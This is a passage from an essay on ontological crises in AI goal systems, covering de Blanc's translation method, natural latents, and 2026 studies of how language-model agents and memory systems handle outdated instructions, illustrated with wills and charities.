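| New sensor readings, A₁ | A₀φ |
| Old transitions, T₀ˣ | φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ |
| Old sensor readings, A₀ | A₁φ⁻¹ |

De Blanc measures each mismatch by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. If p is the correct set of probabilities and q is an approximation, the divergence is

D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ)

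It is zero when q equals p and grows as q gives less probability to things that are likely under p. If q rules out something that can happen under p, the divergence is infinite. Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. For matrices, De Blanc adds up the divergences of the columns. The method chooses the φ and φ⁻¹ that make this total as small as possible:

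Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The formula printed in his paper has an extra φ or φ⁻¹ in each sensor term, so the matrices are the wrong sizes to multiply. The version above follows his written description.

The result depends only on the structure of the models, so renaming the states doesn't change it. If the two models are identical apart from their labels, φ should match their states exactly, and if they are nearly identical, the match should be close. De Blanc expects a useful match because both models describe the same reality and so should resemble each other.

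### A corridor with an extra place

De Blanc tried the method on an agent whose model of a corridor has four places in a row. The agent can move left or right, and stays put if it tries to walk through an end wall. Its sensors show whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places.

His program started from random values and adjusted them step by step to reduce the total divergence. It settled on several different answers, and he published the best of ten runs:

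| Old place | New 1 (left end) | New 2 | New 3 (middle) | New 4 | New 5 (right end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column shows how φ translates one new place. New places 1, 2, 4 and 5 match old places 1, 2, 3 and 4, and new place 3, in the middle, is split almost equally between old places 2 and 3. The old goal gave a value of 1 to old place 4 and 0 to the rest, so the new goal gives 1 to new place 5 and 0 to the rest. The agent goes to the right end, as most people would expect.

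Bayesian Investor's *Ontological Crises* (2018) points out that descriptions of the problem usually rely on examples where it is fairly obvious what people would want. The right end of a corridor is one such example. If the goal had instead been to stand at the third of the four places, the new values would be 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0 (the third row of the table), so the agent would go to new place 4.

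Whether that is right depends on why the third place mattered. If the programmers wanted the agent one step from the right-hand door, new place 4 is correct. If they wanted it two steps from the left-hand door, it should stand in the middle, to which the method assigns about half as much value. If they wanted it to guard a machine at the third place, it should find out where the machine is. The method would return the same five numbers in every case, because it divides the value according to structural resemblance alone.

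Evidence about the reason could reverse the ranking. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the programmers were counting from the left-hand door and a 30 per cent chance that they were counting from the right. The middle place would then be worth 0.7 and new place 4 would be worth 0.3. An executor would reason the same way if a woman who wrongly thought her lane had four houses left her piano to "the third house in the lane". She presumably had a family in mind, and the executor would try to find out which one.

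The middle place also shows how the choice of measure affects the values. When the agent moves right from there, it is certain to reach new place 4, but the translated prediction gives new place 4 a probability of only about 0.36 and the right end about 0.50. The result is a divergence of about 1.5 bits. If the middle place were sent wholly to old place 2, the divergence for moving left would be infinite. Moving left from old place 2 leads to the left end, which φ⁻¹ translates as the new left end, so the translated prediction would rule out new place 2, where the agent would actually be. Splitting the middle place avoids this. The value of 0.496 therefore depends partly on how the Kullback–Leibler divergence treats impossible events, which has nothing to do with anyone's reasons for choosing the third place.

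Readers raised two objections in an online discussion of de Blanc's paper, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. One thought that changing ontologies involved so many hard philosophical problems that the search for specific algorithms was doomed, or at least highly premature. Another asked why de Blanc had used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives a different answer when the two probability distributions are swapped. This asymmetry is not much of an objection, since he specifies which set of probabilities counts as correct and tests the translation in both directions. But he gives no reason to think that this measure, rather than another, reflects what a programmer cares about.

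### Translating there and back

De Blanc observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the starting state. This is true of the ends of the corridor but not of the middle. New places 2 and 4 return to themselves with a probability of 0.715. The middle place does so with a probability of only 0.276, and is more likely to come back as new place 2 (0.360) or new place 4 (0.355). The four-place model has no middle place, so translating into it loses information about the middle.

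Goals can drift in the same way. Suppose the goal is to stand at the third place in the old model. Translating it into the new model and back gives the third place a value of 0.856 and the second, which was worth nothing, a value of 0.134. After another round trip, the values are about 0.75 and 0.23. A delegate would rarely return to a model it had discarded, but one that moved through many models could lose a little of its goal each time, as a charitable fund can lose some of its original purpose when courts redirect it more than once. The delegate can reduce the drift by keeping the original goal and model and translating from them each time.

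De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. He acknowledges that it would take too much computing for large models and that it assumes the agent's sensors and actions never change. He asks how to handle new sensors, time steps of different lengths and models with continuous quantities. He also suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes. Such research might help programmers who want an agent to serve human values.

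### When carbon atoms have parts

AI researchers often study the problem with an imaginary *diamond maximiser*, an agent that tries to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. They chose diamond because it seems easy to define as carbon atoms that are each bonded to four others. They give the agent unlimited computing power, so the only difficulty is telling it what to make.

Suppose an agent's programmers know about atoms but not what atoms contain. In the agent's model, carbon is a basic kind of object labelled "type 6", and the goal is to maximise the number of type-6 objects bonded to exactly four others. The agent then does experiments showing that atoms have nuclei made of protons and neutrons. If it adopts a nuclear model, that model has no type-6 objects to count.

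Most people would tell the agent to treat a carbon atom as an atom whose nucleus has six protons. Attaching a term from an old goal to something in a new ontology is called *rebinding*. It settles questions the programmers never considered, such as whether a crystal of carbon-14 counts as diamond. Most carbon atoms have six neutrons, but carbon-14 atoms have eight. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds, so the crystal would at first be about as hard and clear as any diamond. But it is radioactive, and half of its atoms would turn into nitrogen in about 5,700 years.

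The agent could know all of this and still not know whether carbon-14 counts. It probably does if the programmers wanted diamonds for cutting tools, because the tools would wear out long before the atoms decayed, but it does not if they wanted a material that would last for ever. The original goal treated all carbon atoms alike because the programmers did not know that they differed, so deciding whether to include carbon-14 means judging what was worth making.

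The agent could use a structural description, such as "things bonded to four similar things", but the atoms in a silicon crystal are arranged in the same way. It could look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds, but glass jewels cause similar pictures. The descriptions all fit ordinary diamonds well enough but differ in which other things they cover, as with the features that separate in model splintering.

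The same difficulty arises with terms that matter more than "diamond". Someone who cares about persons, but has only had to think about human beings, might learn that a person's mind depends on many separate abilities, such as planning, empathy and language. Chimpanzees have some of these abilities and lack others. Redefining "person" as a certain combination of abilities then determines how much chimpanzees matter, even if the aim was only to describe human beings more precisely.

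A practical agent would probably meet the problem well before it discovered any new physics. It would model an aeroplane as wings and engines for some purposes and in more detail for others, rather than tracking every atom, and it might reorganise these models whenever it found a more efficient way to represent something. If the AI delegate in Hu and Long's design moved to a newer AI model, its representation of "my photographs" could change even though the photographs stayed the same.

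### Agents that keep their old ontology

Not every agent would go through an ontological crisis. If the programmers define both the goal and every hypothesis the agent can consider in terms of indivisible atoms, the agent can never adopt a nuclear model. It will either predict its observations badly or find an explanation that uses only indivisible atoms. If the agent has unlimited computing power, the best such explanation might be that a vast computer, built from indivisible atoms, simulates nuclear physics and feeds the results to the agent's sensors.

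The goal stays well defined for this agent, since its model still contains type-6 objects. But the agent would try to increase the number of diamonds in the imaginary universe outside the computer, and nobody can predict what it would then do in the real one. In practice it would care only about universes made of indivisible atoms, and ours isn't one. So the objection is correct that a fixed ontology prevents the crisis, but the programmers still don't get their diamonds. A trustee who refused to believe that Czechoslovakia had broken up could likewise still interpret the bequest for its libraries.

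A compromise would let the agent use any model for prediction but require it to judge the results in its original terms. People seem to do something like this when they learn that tables are mostly empty space and keep putting plates on them. The agent would still have to translate the new model's predictions into the old terms, which is what de Blanc's φ does.

### The robot that collected coins

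In 2012 the computer engineer Wei Dai described a robot whose job was to collect spare change around its owner's house. Its model of the world contained everyday objects, simple physics and a little psychology for people and pets, and its goal was defined in terms of those objects. A prankster "upgraded" the model to modern particle physics. The goal needed a list of objects with shapes and colours, but the new model contained only particles, so the program gave an error and the robot crashed.

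A faulty translation could be worse than a crash, which is fairly safe because the owner will notice it. If the robot took "coin" to mean any small disc of copper and nickel, it would still bring home coins, and the owner might not realise for some time that it was also taking parts out of the appliances.

Dai thinks people are in a similar position. We divide the world into ourselves, other people and inanimate matter, and our values apply to those categories. In our mental models, pain is like a label attached to a person, but a list of particles contains no such labels. According to Dai, we have never really translated our values into the terms of physics. We keep the everyday model and use physics to improve a few of its predictions. That works well now, but he doubts it would if people could copy or merge their minds, because it would then be unclear how many people there were.

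Dai also suggests that a principled translation of human values may not exist. Many people dislike arbitrary moral rules, so they would accept a translation only if there were good reasons for choosing it over others. But evolution produced our everyday models piece by piece, and there may be no principled way to convert them into physics. If so, we may be no better off than the robot, and he argues that people who find this prospect bleak may have good reason to.

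Some of his readers replied that there are more likely to be too many acceptable translations than none, with no way to choose among them. For example, many rules about particles would have the robot pick up the coins under the sofa. Those rules would give different results for foreign coins, worn-out coins and tokens, which the robot's original program never settled. In practice, both problems leave a delegate with no principled reason to act on any particular translation.

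Another reply is that a goal defined over an everyday model already concerns the real world, because some process connects the two. Light bounces off a coin and enters the robot's camera, and a program then adds a coin to the model. Let g be the process that turns the state of the world into the model. Then the goal U assigns a value, U(g(world)), to any state of the world, whatever the world consists of. Learning particle physics lets us describe g in more detail, but it doesn't make the goal meaningless.

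This is a strong reply to the claim that a goal loses its meaning when the model changes, because the robot's camera and recognition program still respond to particular arrangements of particles. But g also includes the robot's mistakes. If the robot mistakes chocolate coins in gold foil for money, U(g(world)) gives them the same value as real coins. To exclude them, someone has to decide which of the robot's responses were errors, and that requires a view of what the owner wanted coins for. The process may also have no settled response to things the robot has never encountered. Defenders of this reply accept that something like this happens, but they hold that the change of ontology is then complete. They treat criticising our old judgements in the light of what we have learned as a separate task, though it is most of what a delegate has to do.

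Dai also doubts that losing faith in God is a severe ontological crisis, because the believer can remove God from the old model and keep the rest, while Dai's robot had to replace its whole model. But the robot's coins still exist as collections of particles, so its goal still refers to something, whereas the wish of a person who wanted above all to please God no longer does. When carrying out a dead person's instructions, whether the thing they cared about still exists under some description seems to matter more than how much of the model has changed.

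### Why temperature carries over

Some terms survive changes of model well. Physicists kept the concept of temperature when they moved from classical to quantum theory, and people who have never heard of either theory use it too. Wentworth and Lorell set out conditions that explain this and would let an agent check in advance whether one of its concepts will survive a change of model.

In *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025), Alice and Bob each have a model of the same environment. Both models make the same predictions about two things Alice and Bob can observe, X₁ and X₂. But the models may differ completely in their *latent variables*, the unobserved quantities they use to explain the observations. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that two theories can agree in all their predictions and still describe quite different underlying worlds. Alice wants to be sure that anyone who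 knows the value of Bob's latent variable could work out the value of hers, whatever variable Bob uses.

The proof relies on two conditions. A latent variable Λ satisfies *mediation* if it explains everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. Once you know Λ, learning X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

For example, rolls of a loaded die are related because the die favours certain numbers. If you know exactly how the die is loaded, the earlier rolls don't help you predict the next one.

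A variable satisfies *redundancy* if you can work it out from either observation alone:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The colour of a bicycle is an example, because any small patch of a photograph of its frame shows it. A variable that satisfies both conditions is a *natural latent*.

Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice's and Bob's variables both satisfy mediation. They prove that Alice has her guarantee if and only if her variable also satisfies redundancy.

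To see why redundancy is enough, suppose we fix the value of Bob's variable. Because his variable satisfies mediation, X₁ and X₂ are now independent. Alice's variable equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂), so these must always match. Two independent quantities can always match only if neither varies. Alice's variable therefore has a single value for each value of Bob's, so Bob can work it out from his own.

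Redundancy is also necessary because Bob could use X₁ itself as his variable. This satisfies mediation, since once X₁ is known there is nothing more to learn about it. Bob must then be able to work out Alice's variable from X₁ alone. He could also use X₂, so he must be able to work out her variable from X₂ alone too. These two requirements make up the redundancy condition.

Temperature meets both conditions, or very nearly does. If the gas in a sealed tank has settled to an even temperature, we can find that temperature by measuring a small portion from either end, which satisfies redundancy. Once we know the temperature, the detailed movements of the molecules in one portion give us almost no further information about those in the other, which satisfies mediation. Any other theory that makes the same predictions about the two portions, and explains what they have in common, must therefore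 contain enough information to work out the temperature. De Blanc's temperature agent could keep its goal when it adopted a quantum model if its programmers had defined the goal by this shared quantity rather than by the movement of particular atoms.

A goal about one particular molecule would have no such guarantee, because nothing can be learned about that molecule from a portion of gas at the other end of the tank. Someone using another model could explain everything the two portions have in common without tracking the molecule.

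### How far the guarantee extends

Few real concepts meet the theorem's conditions exactly, but the theorem also works approximately. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether most of the flips were heads, then does the same with another 1,000. The two batches usually have the same majority. On average, knowing one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias can work out the majority with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty, roughly an eighth of the uncertainty in a fair toss.

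That is an average over all the coins Carol might have. For a coin that strongly favours heads, the majority is practically certain. Most of the uncertainty comes from coins that are nearly fair, where knowing the bias hardly helps. A concept could therefore translate well on average and still fail in borderline cases, which are usually the ones people take to court. Two chips from the same stone would each show whether it was diamond or glass, so that distinction should survive a change of model. This does not settle whether carbon-14 counts.

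The theorem also helps explain why some scientific terms survive. If an old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and a new theory explains everything those parts have in common, any natural latent in the old theory can be worked out from the new one. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this to check whether their concepts are likely to survive theories nobody has thought of yet. The two theories need not agree on everything, which fits the history of "mass", where the two candidates Field identified differ noticeably only at speeds for which Newton's predictions were wrong.

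There is also evidence that different minds tend to form the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell note that babies learn new words from a few examples, which would be impossible if they had to consider every possible meaning, and that different neural networks seem to form broadly similar internal representations. An AI delegate that moved to a new model would therefore probably still have concepts close to "hospital", "child" and "money". But this evidence is about common concepts, and it is less reassuring about a phrase such as "the way I keep them now", which one of Hu and Long's participants used about their photographs, because no other mind has had much reason to form that concept.

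Even an exact translation may not preserve what the principal cared about. A modern astronomer could translate "the morning star" and "the evening star" as Venus before sunrise and Venus after sunset, and so carry out both of the Greek's gifts. But the Greek might not have wanted to make both gifts if he had known that the two stars were the same planet.

### A hospital before and after a merger

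Institutions look like good natural latents. Suppose that in 1980 a town has two hospitals of equal size, St Luke's and the Royal Infirmary. St Luke's treats children in Hill Road, and the Infirmary treats adults in Station Road. Each has its own nurses and headed paper. You can identify a patient's hospital from any one of the name on the appointment letter, the building, the nurse or the kind of treatment, so redundancy holds. Once you know the hospital, knowing the exact room where the patient waits helps you little in predicting which nurse is on duty, so mediation roughly holds too.

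People who describe the town in different ways should therefore all be able to pick out St Luke's, whether they think of it as a legal body, a building or a group of colleagues.

The hospitals merge in 1995, and the new managers reorganise them:

| Feature | What it showed about St Luke's in 1980 | What has happened by 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | St Luke's used it on all its letters | A ward for adults in Station Road uses it |
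| Premises | St Luke's was in Hill Road | The Hill Road building is a clinic for adults |
| Staff | St Luke's nurses worked only there | Half of them work in each building |
| Work | St Luke's treated the town's children | Children go to Station Road |

In 1980 you could work out which hospital a nurse worked for from the building alone. By 2000, each building had equal numbers of nurses from the two old hospitals, so knowing the building didn't help you work out which one a nurse came from. The uncertainty had gone from zero to one bit, the maximum with two possible answers. Here the theorem would guarantee only that the uncertainty after translation is no more than two bits, which is worthless because it can never be more than one.

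A more basic obstacle is that the theorem assumes Alice and Bob make the same predictions about what they observe. Someone still using the 1980 model would expect to find children in Hill Road, while someone with an accurate model of the town in 2000 would expect them in Station Road. The theorem therefore doesn't show how to translate one model into the other.

The two people could still agree about the records from 1980. The theorem does apply to those observations, and a historian with a modern model could identify St Luke's in every letter and photograph from that year. An executor could then learn what the testator's words referred to when she wrote them, but could not identify the recipient in 2000, because the records don't show what she would have wanted after the features separated.

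The theorem is therefore more useful when someone has corrected a model than when the world has changed. Gas in a tank behaves the same way before and after physicists learn quantum theory, so both theories can agree about it, but a merger changes what there is to observe. De Blanc's method has a similar limit. He expects his two models to resemble each other because they describe the same reality, and a town after a merger is not quite the same reality as the town before it. An AI delegate that serves for a long time would have to cope with both kinds of change, and a good translation from its old model would help only when the model had been corrected.

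The idea is still useful when the world has changed only a little. Someone who didn't know that the Brooke Hospital for Animals had moved its work into a new company would still have made correct predictions about almost everything the charity did. Nearly every feature that had identified the old body therefore also identified the new one.

When the features have separated, as at St Luke's, a delegate must choose which to follow. English judges have sometimes followed a charity's funds and sometimes its work. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either, because both identified the hospital equally well before the merger. If the testator's letters showed that she left the money because St Luke's had saved her son's life when he was a child, the delegate would have a reason to follow the children to Station Road. Even an accurate comparison of the two models would not have provided that reason.

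## How language models handle outdated instructions

A delegate that knew why the testator valued St Luke's would have a reason to follow the children to Station Road, but only if it first noticed that the hospital in the will had changed. Noticing that a term no longer refers to anything and working out what its author would have replaced it with are separate tasks, and a delegate can be good at one and poor at the other. Researchers have tested parts of both in large language models, the programs behind current AI assistants and agents. Wentworth and Lorell's work on natural latents suggests that a new model will still have the concept of a hospital, but it could still miss that a particular hospital has closed.

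### Changes that nobody announces

An executor often learns indirectly that an organization has closed, when a letter is returned or a charity's phone number now reaches a dentist's office. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice changes in a user's life that are revealed indirectly. In one example, a user says that he cycles to work every day and months later reports a broken leg. He never mentions cycling again, but an assistant that then plans a week of cycling for him has missed that the injury would keep him from riding.

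The researchers built 400 such scenarios with the help of a model and had human experts review them. They placed the old message and the new one in histories of unrelated conversation up to 150,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long.

They distinguish direct conflicts from propagated ones. In a direct conflict, both messages concern the same fact, as when a user who lived in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In a propagated conflict, the new message concerns a different fact, and the model has to work out what follows from it, as with the broken leg. If McGregor's delegate had found that the Auxiliary for Woodlands was no longer registered, the conflict with her will would have been direct. If it had read only that Woodlands had closed, it would have had to infer that a charity serving the residents had probably closed too.

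Each model answered three kinds of question about every scenario. The table gives the percentage of acceptable answers from the best model tested, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

| What the model had to answer | Gemini, direct | Gemini, propagated | GPT-5.4, direct | GPT-5.4, propagated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does he still cycle to work? | 92 | 69 | 35 | 9 |
| Since he cycles every day, plan his bike maintenance | 30 | 14 | 2 | 2 |
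| Plan his commute for this week | 71 | 55 | 29 | 17 |

Gemini averaged 55.2 per cent and GPT-5.4 averaged 15.7 per cent. Gemini usually identified a belief as outdated when asked about it, but it often followed requests that assumed the belief was still true.

The middle row is the most relevant to wills, because a gift presupposes that its recipient exists. Nothing in "Pay the residue to the Auxiliary for Woodlands" prompts the delegate to consider whether the Auxiliary still exists. Some of the failures in that row are excusable, though. If someone says today that a user with an injured leg cycles every day, the leg may have healed. A delegate carrying out a will has no such excuse, because the will's assumptions date from the day it was signed. A few of the scenarios are also debatable. In one, a user who lived in Portland finds a scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat, and the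 model is supposed to conclude that the user has moved, but the user could be on holiday.

Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February 2026, and several generations of stronger models have followed. *The Memory Trust Gap* (September 2026) still cites 55.2 per cent as the best result, and nobody seems to have published scores for the newest models. The figure is therefore a poor guide to what those models can do.

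An outdated statement can also mislead a model when the correction is beside it. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two small models four numbered statements at a time and told them that later statements replaced earlier ones. Both models answered all 74 questions correctly when one statement gave the current answer and the other three were irrelevant. When the researchers replaced one irrelevant statement with the outdated version of the answer, accuracy fell to 44.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8 per cent for the larger Qwen3-14B.

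Many of the outdated statements were actually true, so the models may have been relying on general knowledge. One "correction" was that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, which is really by Pierre Beaumarchais. A delegate could likewise rely on older knowledge if its training data contained a century of writing about an old hospital and very little about its successor. Deleting the old statement would not be an option, because that statement is the will the delegate has to carry out.

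### Limits that look settled

A delegate that serves for decades cannot recheck everything it believes before every payment. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) studied which beliefs an agent chooses to check. The agent took over six one-line notes about a business and could look up the source records behind two of them. One note recorded that a targeted discount had lost customers and that the company must not use it again. In half the runs, a later record had withdrawn the ban, but the agent would see it only by looking up that note's source. A competitor then cut its prices a second time, which made the discount tempting.

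Across 900 runs of the main experiment, agents checked the ban 20.1 per cent of the time. When Nakayashiki replaced the ban with a neutral remark, the agents checked the same note 66.9 per cent of the time. Stating a limit firmly seems to have made the agents less likely to check whether it still applied. When the ban had been withdrawn and the agents chose their own checks, 116 of 150 decisions (77.3 per cent) followed the outdated note.

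Nakayashiki then replaced one of the agent's two choices with the relevant record. Correct decisions rose from 34 to 145 out of 150, a gain of 74 percentage points with the same number of checks. Agents that had looked up the ban unprompted were right in all 32 cases. So these models, which included Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, nearly always used the correction once they had it. They failed because they did not look for it. Ten other models gained 62 points from the same change.

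The number of checks made a large difference, as a later experiment with the original six models showed:

| Records the agent could check | Runs in which it checked the ban | Expected if it chose at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 | 5.3% | 16.7% |
| 2 of 6 | 17.0% | 33.3% |
| 3 of 6 | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| 4 of 6 | 88.7% | 66.7% |

Agents with one or two checks used them on other things, while agents with four usually checked the ban. A delegate with plenty of time and money might therefore avoid much of the problem by checking more.

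When the agents were allowed two checks, a one-sentence rule to prefer notes with a stated limit on one of the options they were considering raised correct decisions from 16 to 150 out of 150. A rule of the same form to prefer the oldest notes changed nothing, and telling the agents the date of the newest record behind each note did not measurably help.

Nakayashiki acknowledges several limitations. The experiments used six notes and two invented business situations, and do not show how often limits go out of date in real use. The forced check relied on knowing in advance which record mattered. The one-sentence rule worked where the outdated ban happened to cover the tempting option, but in other situations it might make an agent check bans that are still in force. One person ran all the replications.

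The rule would help with only some of the terms in a will. It would prompt a delegate to check a condition such as "no part of it to be spent outside that country", but not obviously the name of a hospital, which looks just as settled and is more likely to no longer refer to anything. In the experiment, a later record also expressly withdrew the ban, which a dead principal cannot do. If Jackson's trustees had checked in 1866, they would have found his will unchanged and a constitutional amendment that did not mention it.

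### Commands that rest on descriptions

Programmers often leave files of standing instructions for coding agents, which are AI systems that write and edit software. Like a will, such a file stays the same while what it describes changes. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a line such as "Use print() for progress messages" is worded as a command but records how the code looked when someone wrote the line. If the code changes, the description becomes false, but the wording of the command stays the same. The software that runs the agent can make this worse by instructing the model to follow the file exactly.

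In *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), agents acted on outdated instructions in two of three test cases. In one, the instruction file named the wrong folder. When the bug report was vague, Claude Haiku used that folder in all 20 runs and Claude Sonnet in 19. When the report named the faulty function, Haiku used it in 4 runs and Sonnet in 12. In the case where no agent went wrong, the task led them to the right file before they needed the instruction.

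Ordinary work can expose some mistakes in an estate in the same way. A payment to a dissolved charity will probably bounce, but one to the Mill Street charity, which sold its hospital and became a landlord, would go through, and nothing in the transaction would alert the delegate.

The cause of such a mistake may also be hard to trace. Agents used an outdated path in 133 runs but mentioned the instruction file beforehand in only two, so someone reading an agent's log would usually find no reference to the instruction responsible.

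Warnings do not necessarily solve the problem. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents whose earlier experience of an online service was out of date. Telling them that the service had changed raised their success rate only to 50 per cent, while an instruction that made them search the documentation raised it to 99 per cent. When the documentation did not contain the answer, they succeeded only 25 per cent of the time, despite searching it. Checking the result afterwards also worked, but took more than twice as many calls to the model because the agents did things the old way first and then corrected them, which may not be possible for an executor who has already paid the wrong charity.

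### Keeping track of what has lapsed

Some designers try to correct outdated beliefs in the agent's memory, before the agent uses them to make a decision. Chao and colleagues studied an existing memory system called LightMem. When new evidence arrived, LightMem found the matching old entry in 60.5 per cent of cases, but it classified only 3.3 per cent of those entries as needing an update. The rest stayed in memory alongside the new versions.

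The STALE paper also presents a prototype, CUPMem, which processes related memories as soon as new evidence arrives. It keeps, retires or replaces each one, or marks the matter as unknown. With the same underlying model, this raised the overall STALE score from 8.7 to 68.0 per cent. CUPMem did best when asked outright whether the old belief still held, scoring 91 per cent for direct conflicts and 89 per cent for propagated ones. On requests that assumed the old belief, it scored 78 and 75 per cent, whereas the model alone had scored zero. On neutral requests it scored only 32 and 43 per cent, so a model with a well-kept memory can still fail to use it when nothing in the request raises the subject.

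*PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also records which memories depend on which. Suppose an agent remembers that a hotel has rooms, recommends it for that reason and plans a trip around the recommendation. When the agent learns that the hotel is full, PACMI labels the original memory "superseded", the recommendation "needs verification" and the plan "historical only". A memory about something else at the same hotel stays "active", because it does not depend on whether rooms are available. PACMI keeps the text of every memory, whatever its label.

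Keeping the original text helps a delegate, because it still needs the old records to find out what the testator meant by a name. *StaleBench* (2026) describes a memory library, LangMem, whose updates instead rewrite the stored text. A delegate that updated its notes on a will this way would be left with its own substitutions in place of the testator's words.

PACMI answered three of 300 test questions wrong, and 11 with dependency tracing switched off, a difference that could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues also supplied the links between memories by hand, and they acknowledge that finding such links in ordinary text remains to be done. Finding them would be most of the work of applying the method to a will. McGregor presumably chose the Auxiliary because her son lived at Woodlands, but a delegate would have to guess that reason before it could mark her gift as needing verification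 when he moved.

A simpler method is to follow the latest statement. In a test of plain factual updates, *TEPA* (2026) reports that a system for revoking old memories scored 0.890, compared with 0.630 when revocation was turned off. The latest-statement rule also scored 0.890. That rule works when people are updating facts about themselves, but after a principal dies, the latest statements about what the will means come from other people, and some of them, like British Camelids, stand to gain from a particular reading.

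### Filling the gap

A delegate that knows a term has failed has to decide what to do instead. The best evidence on whether models can supply what an author would have written comes from Arbel and Hoffman's contract experiments. Models recovered 88 per cent of the hidden terms. Lawyers recovered far fewer, only slightly more than the 55 per cent recovered by ordinary readers. Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would have scored 25 per cent.

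One contract was between a rapper and his booking agency. The hidden clause entitled the agency to its commission even if the show did not happen, unless the agency's gross negligence was the cause. Readers saw the rest of the contract, learned that the artist had cancelled after a fall, and had to judge whether the agency could still claim its commission. Those who answered correctly then had to say when the agency would lose it. Across the three contracts in the main study, people answered both questions correctly about 26 per cent of the time and models 54 per cent.

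Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about what contracts contain, and the other third from the particular document. When they gave the models only a contract's title, the models still scored 68 per cent. On a law firm's fee agreement, the models did as well without the text as with it. On the rapper's contract, which was less typical, their accuracy without the text fell almost to chance.

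Arbel and Hoffman then tested the models on 119 recent commercial contracts, and the models recovered 87 per cent of the hidden terms. The models were right 93.6 per cent of the time when a term followed the usual legal or market practice, but only 59.8 per cent when it reversed that practice. A model sorted the terms into usual and unusual, so they treat these two figures as suggestive. Together with the overall score, the figures imply that about 22 of the contracts had unusual terms and produced nearly 60 per cent of the errors.

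Asking several models did not remove the weakness. All six got the same five contracts wrong, each of which reversed a usual practice, and they all gave the same wrong answer on two of them. A delegate that consulted six models could easily take their agreement as confirmation when it came from a shared assumption.

A delegate is likely to need a language model's prediction most when the testator was eccentric, which is also when a prediction based on what people usually do is least reliable. Suppose a man cuts out his children and leaves everything to the village brass band, which later dissolves. The model's prediction might be the children, whom he deliberately excluded, or a youth orchestra he had never heard of. His will shows that he rejected the usual choice once, but it may contain little evidence of what he would choose next. For a woman who left her money to her children in equal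 shares, the prediction would probably be right, but the intestacy rules would often reach a similar result without a model.

### One rule, several readings

Two models can also read the same instruction differently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which five smaller open models judged whether responses in real conversations complied with each of 56 rules. The rules came from principles that the AI company Anthropic had published for its model Claude. For 20 of them, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the models disagreed in more than 85 per cent of conversations.

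The researchers measured disagreement by *entropy*. If P(y) is the share of judges who give the answer y, then

D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

D is zero when every judge agrees. It is about 0.72 bits when four of five judges agree and about 0.97 when they split three to two.

The researchers told the judges how to interpret the five rules they had disagreed about most. They tested 12 methods adapted from those that lawyers use for statutes, such as reading a rule narrowly by its words or broadly by its purpose. On all five rules, the judges disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when they were given no method. How much the methods reduced disagreement depended on the rule. Many methods helped with a rule about making assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the one about benefiting humanity.

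Without a stated method of interpretation, all five models tended to read rules broadly, some more strongly than others, though most of them read some rules narrowly. Hu and Long's agent may move to newer models while bound by the same will, so its reading of a gift could change from narrow to broad even though the will's wording had not changed. Stating a method in advance would reduce that risk, but the testator would still have to choose the method, because a broad reading would save gifts like Gurney's that she may not have wanted saved.

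He and colleagues also tried rewriting the rules, with one model playing 12 interpreters. A rule about minimising threats to humanity began with an average entropy of 0.413 bits, about what would result if one of the 12 dissented in every conversation. Revising the rule reduced this to 0.033. But a revision can increase agreement by changing what a rule means. One original rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, and the revision only required them not to "promote or condone" these things. Most of the human reviewers did not think the meaning had shifted substantially. Yet a trustee could have satisfied the second version of an anti-slavery instruction by doing nothing, although Jackson left his money for active opposition to slavery. He and colleagues warn that consistent judgments need not match what the author of a rule intended.

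### Sensitivity to wording

A single model can also give conflicting answers to the same question. Arbel and Hoffman quote the legal scholar Jonathan Choi's objection that models' legal judgments are "highly sensitive to prompt phrasing, output processing methods, and choice of model". They also cite Brandon Waldon and colleagues, who argue that users can exploit this sensitivity to get the reading they already prefer. A trustee who favoured the parish over the hospital in Gurney's case could keep rephrasing the question until the model gave that answer.

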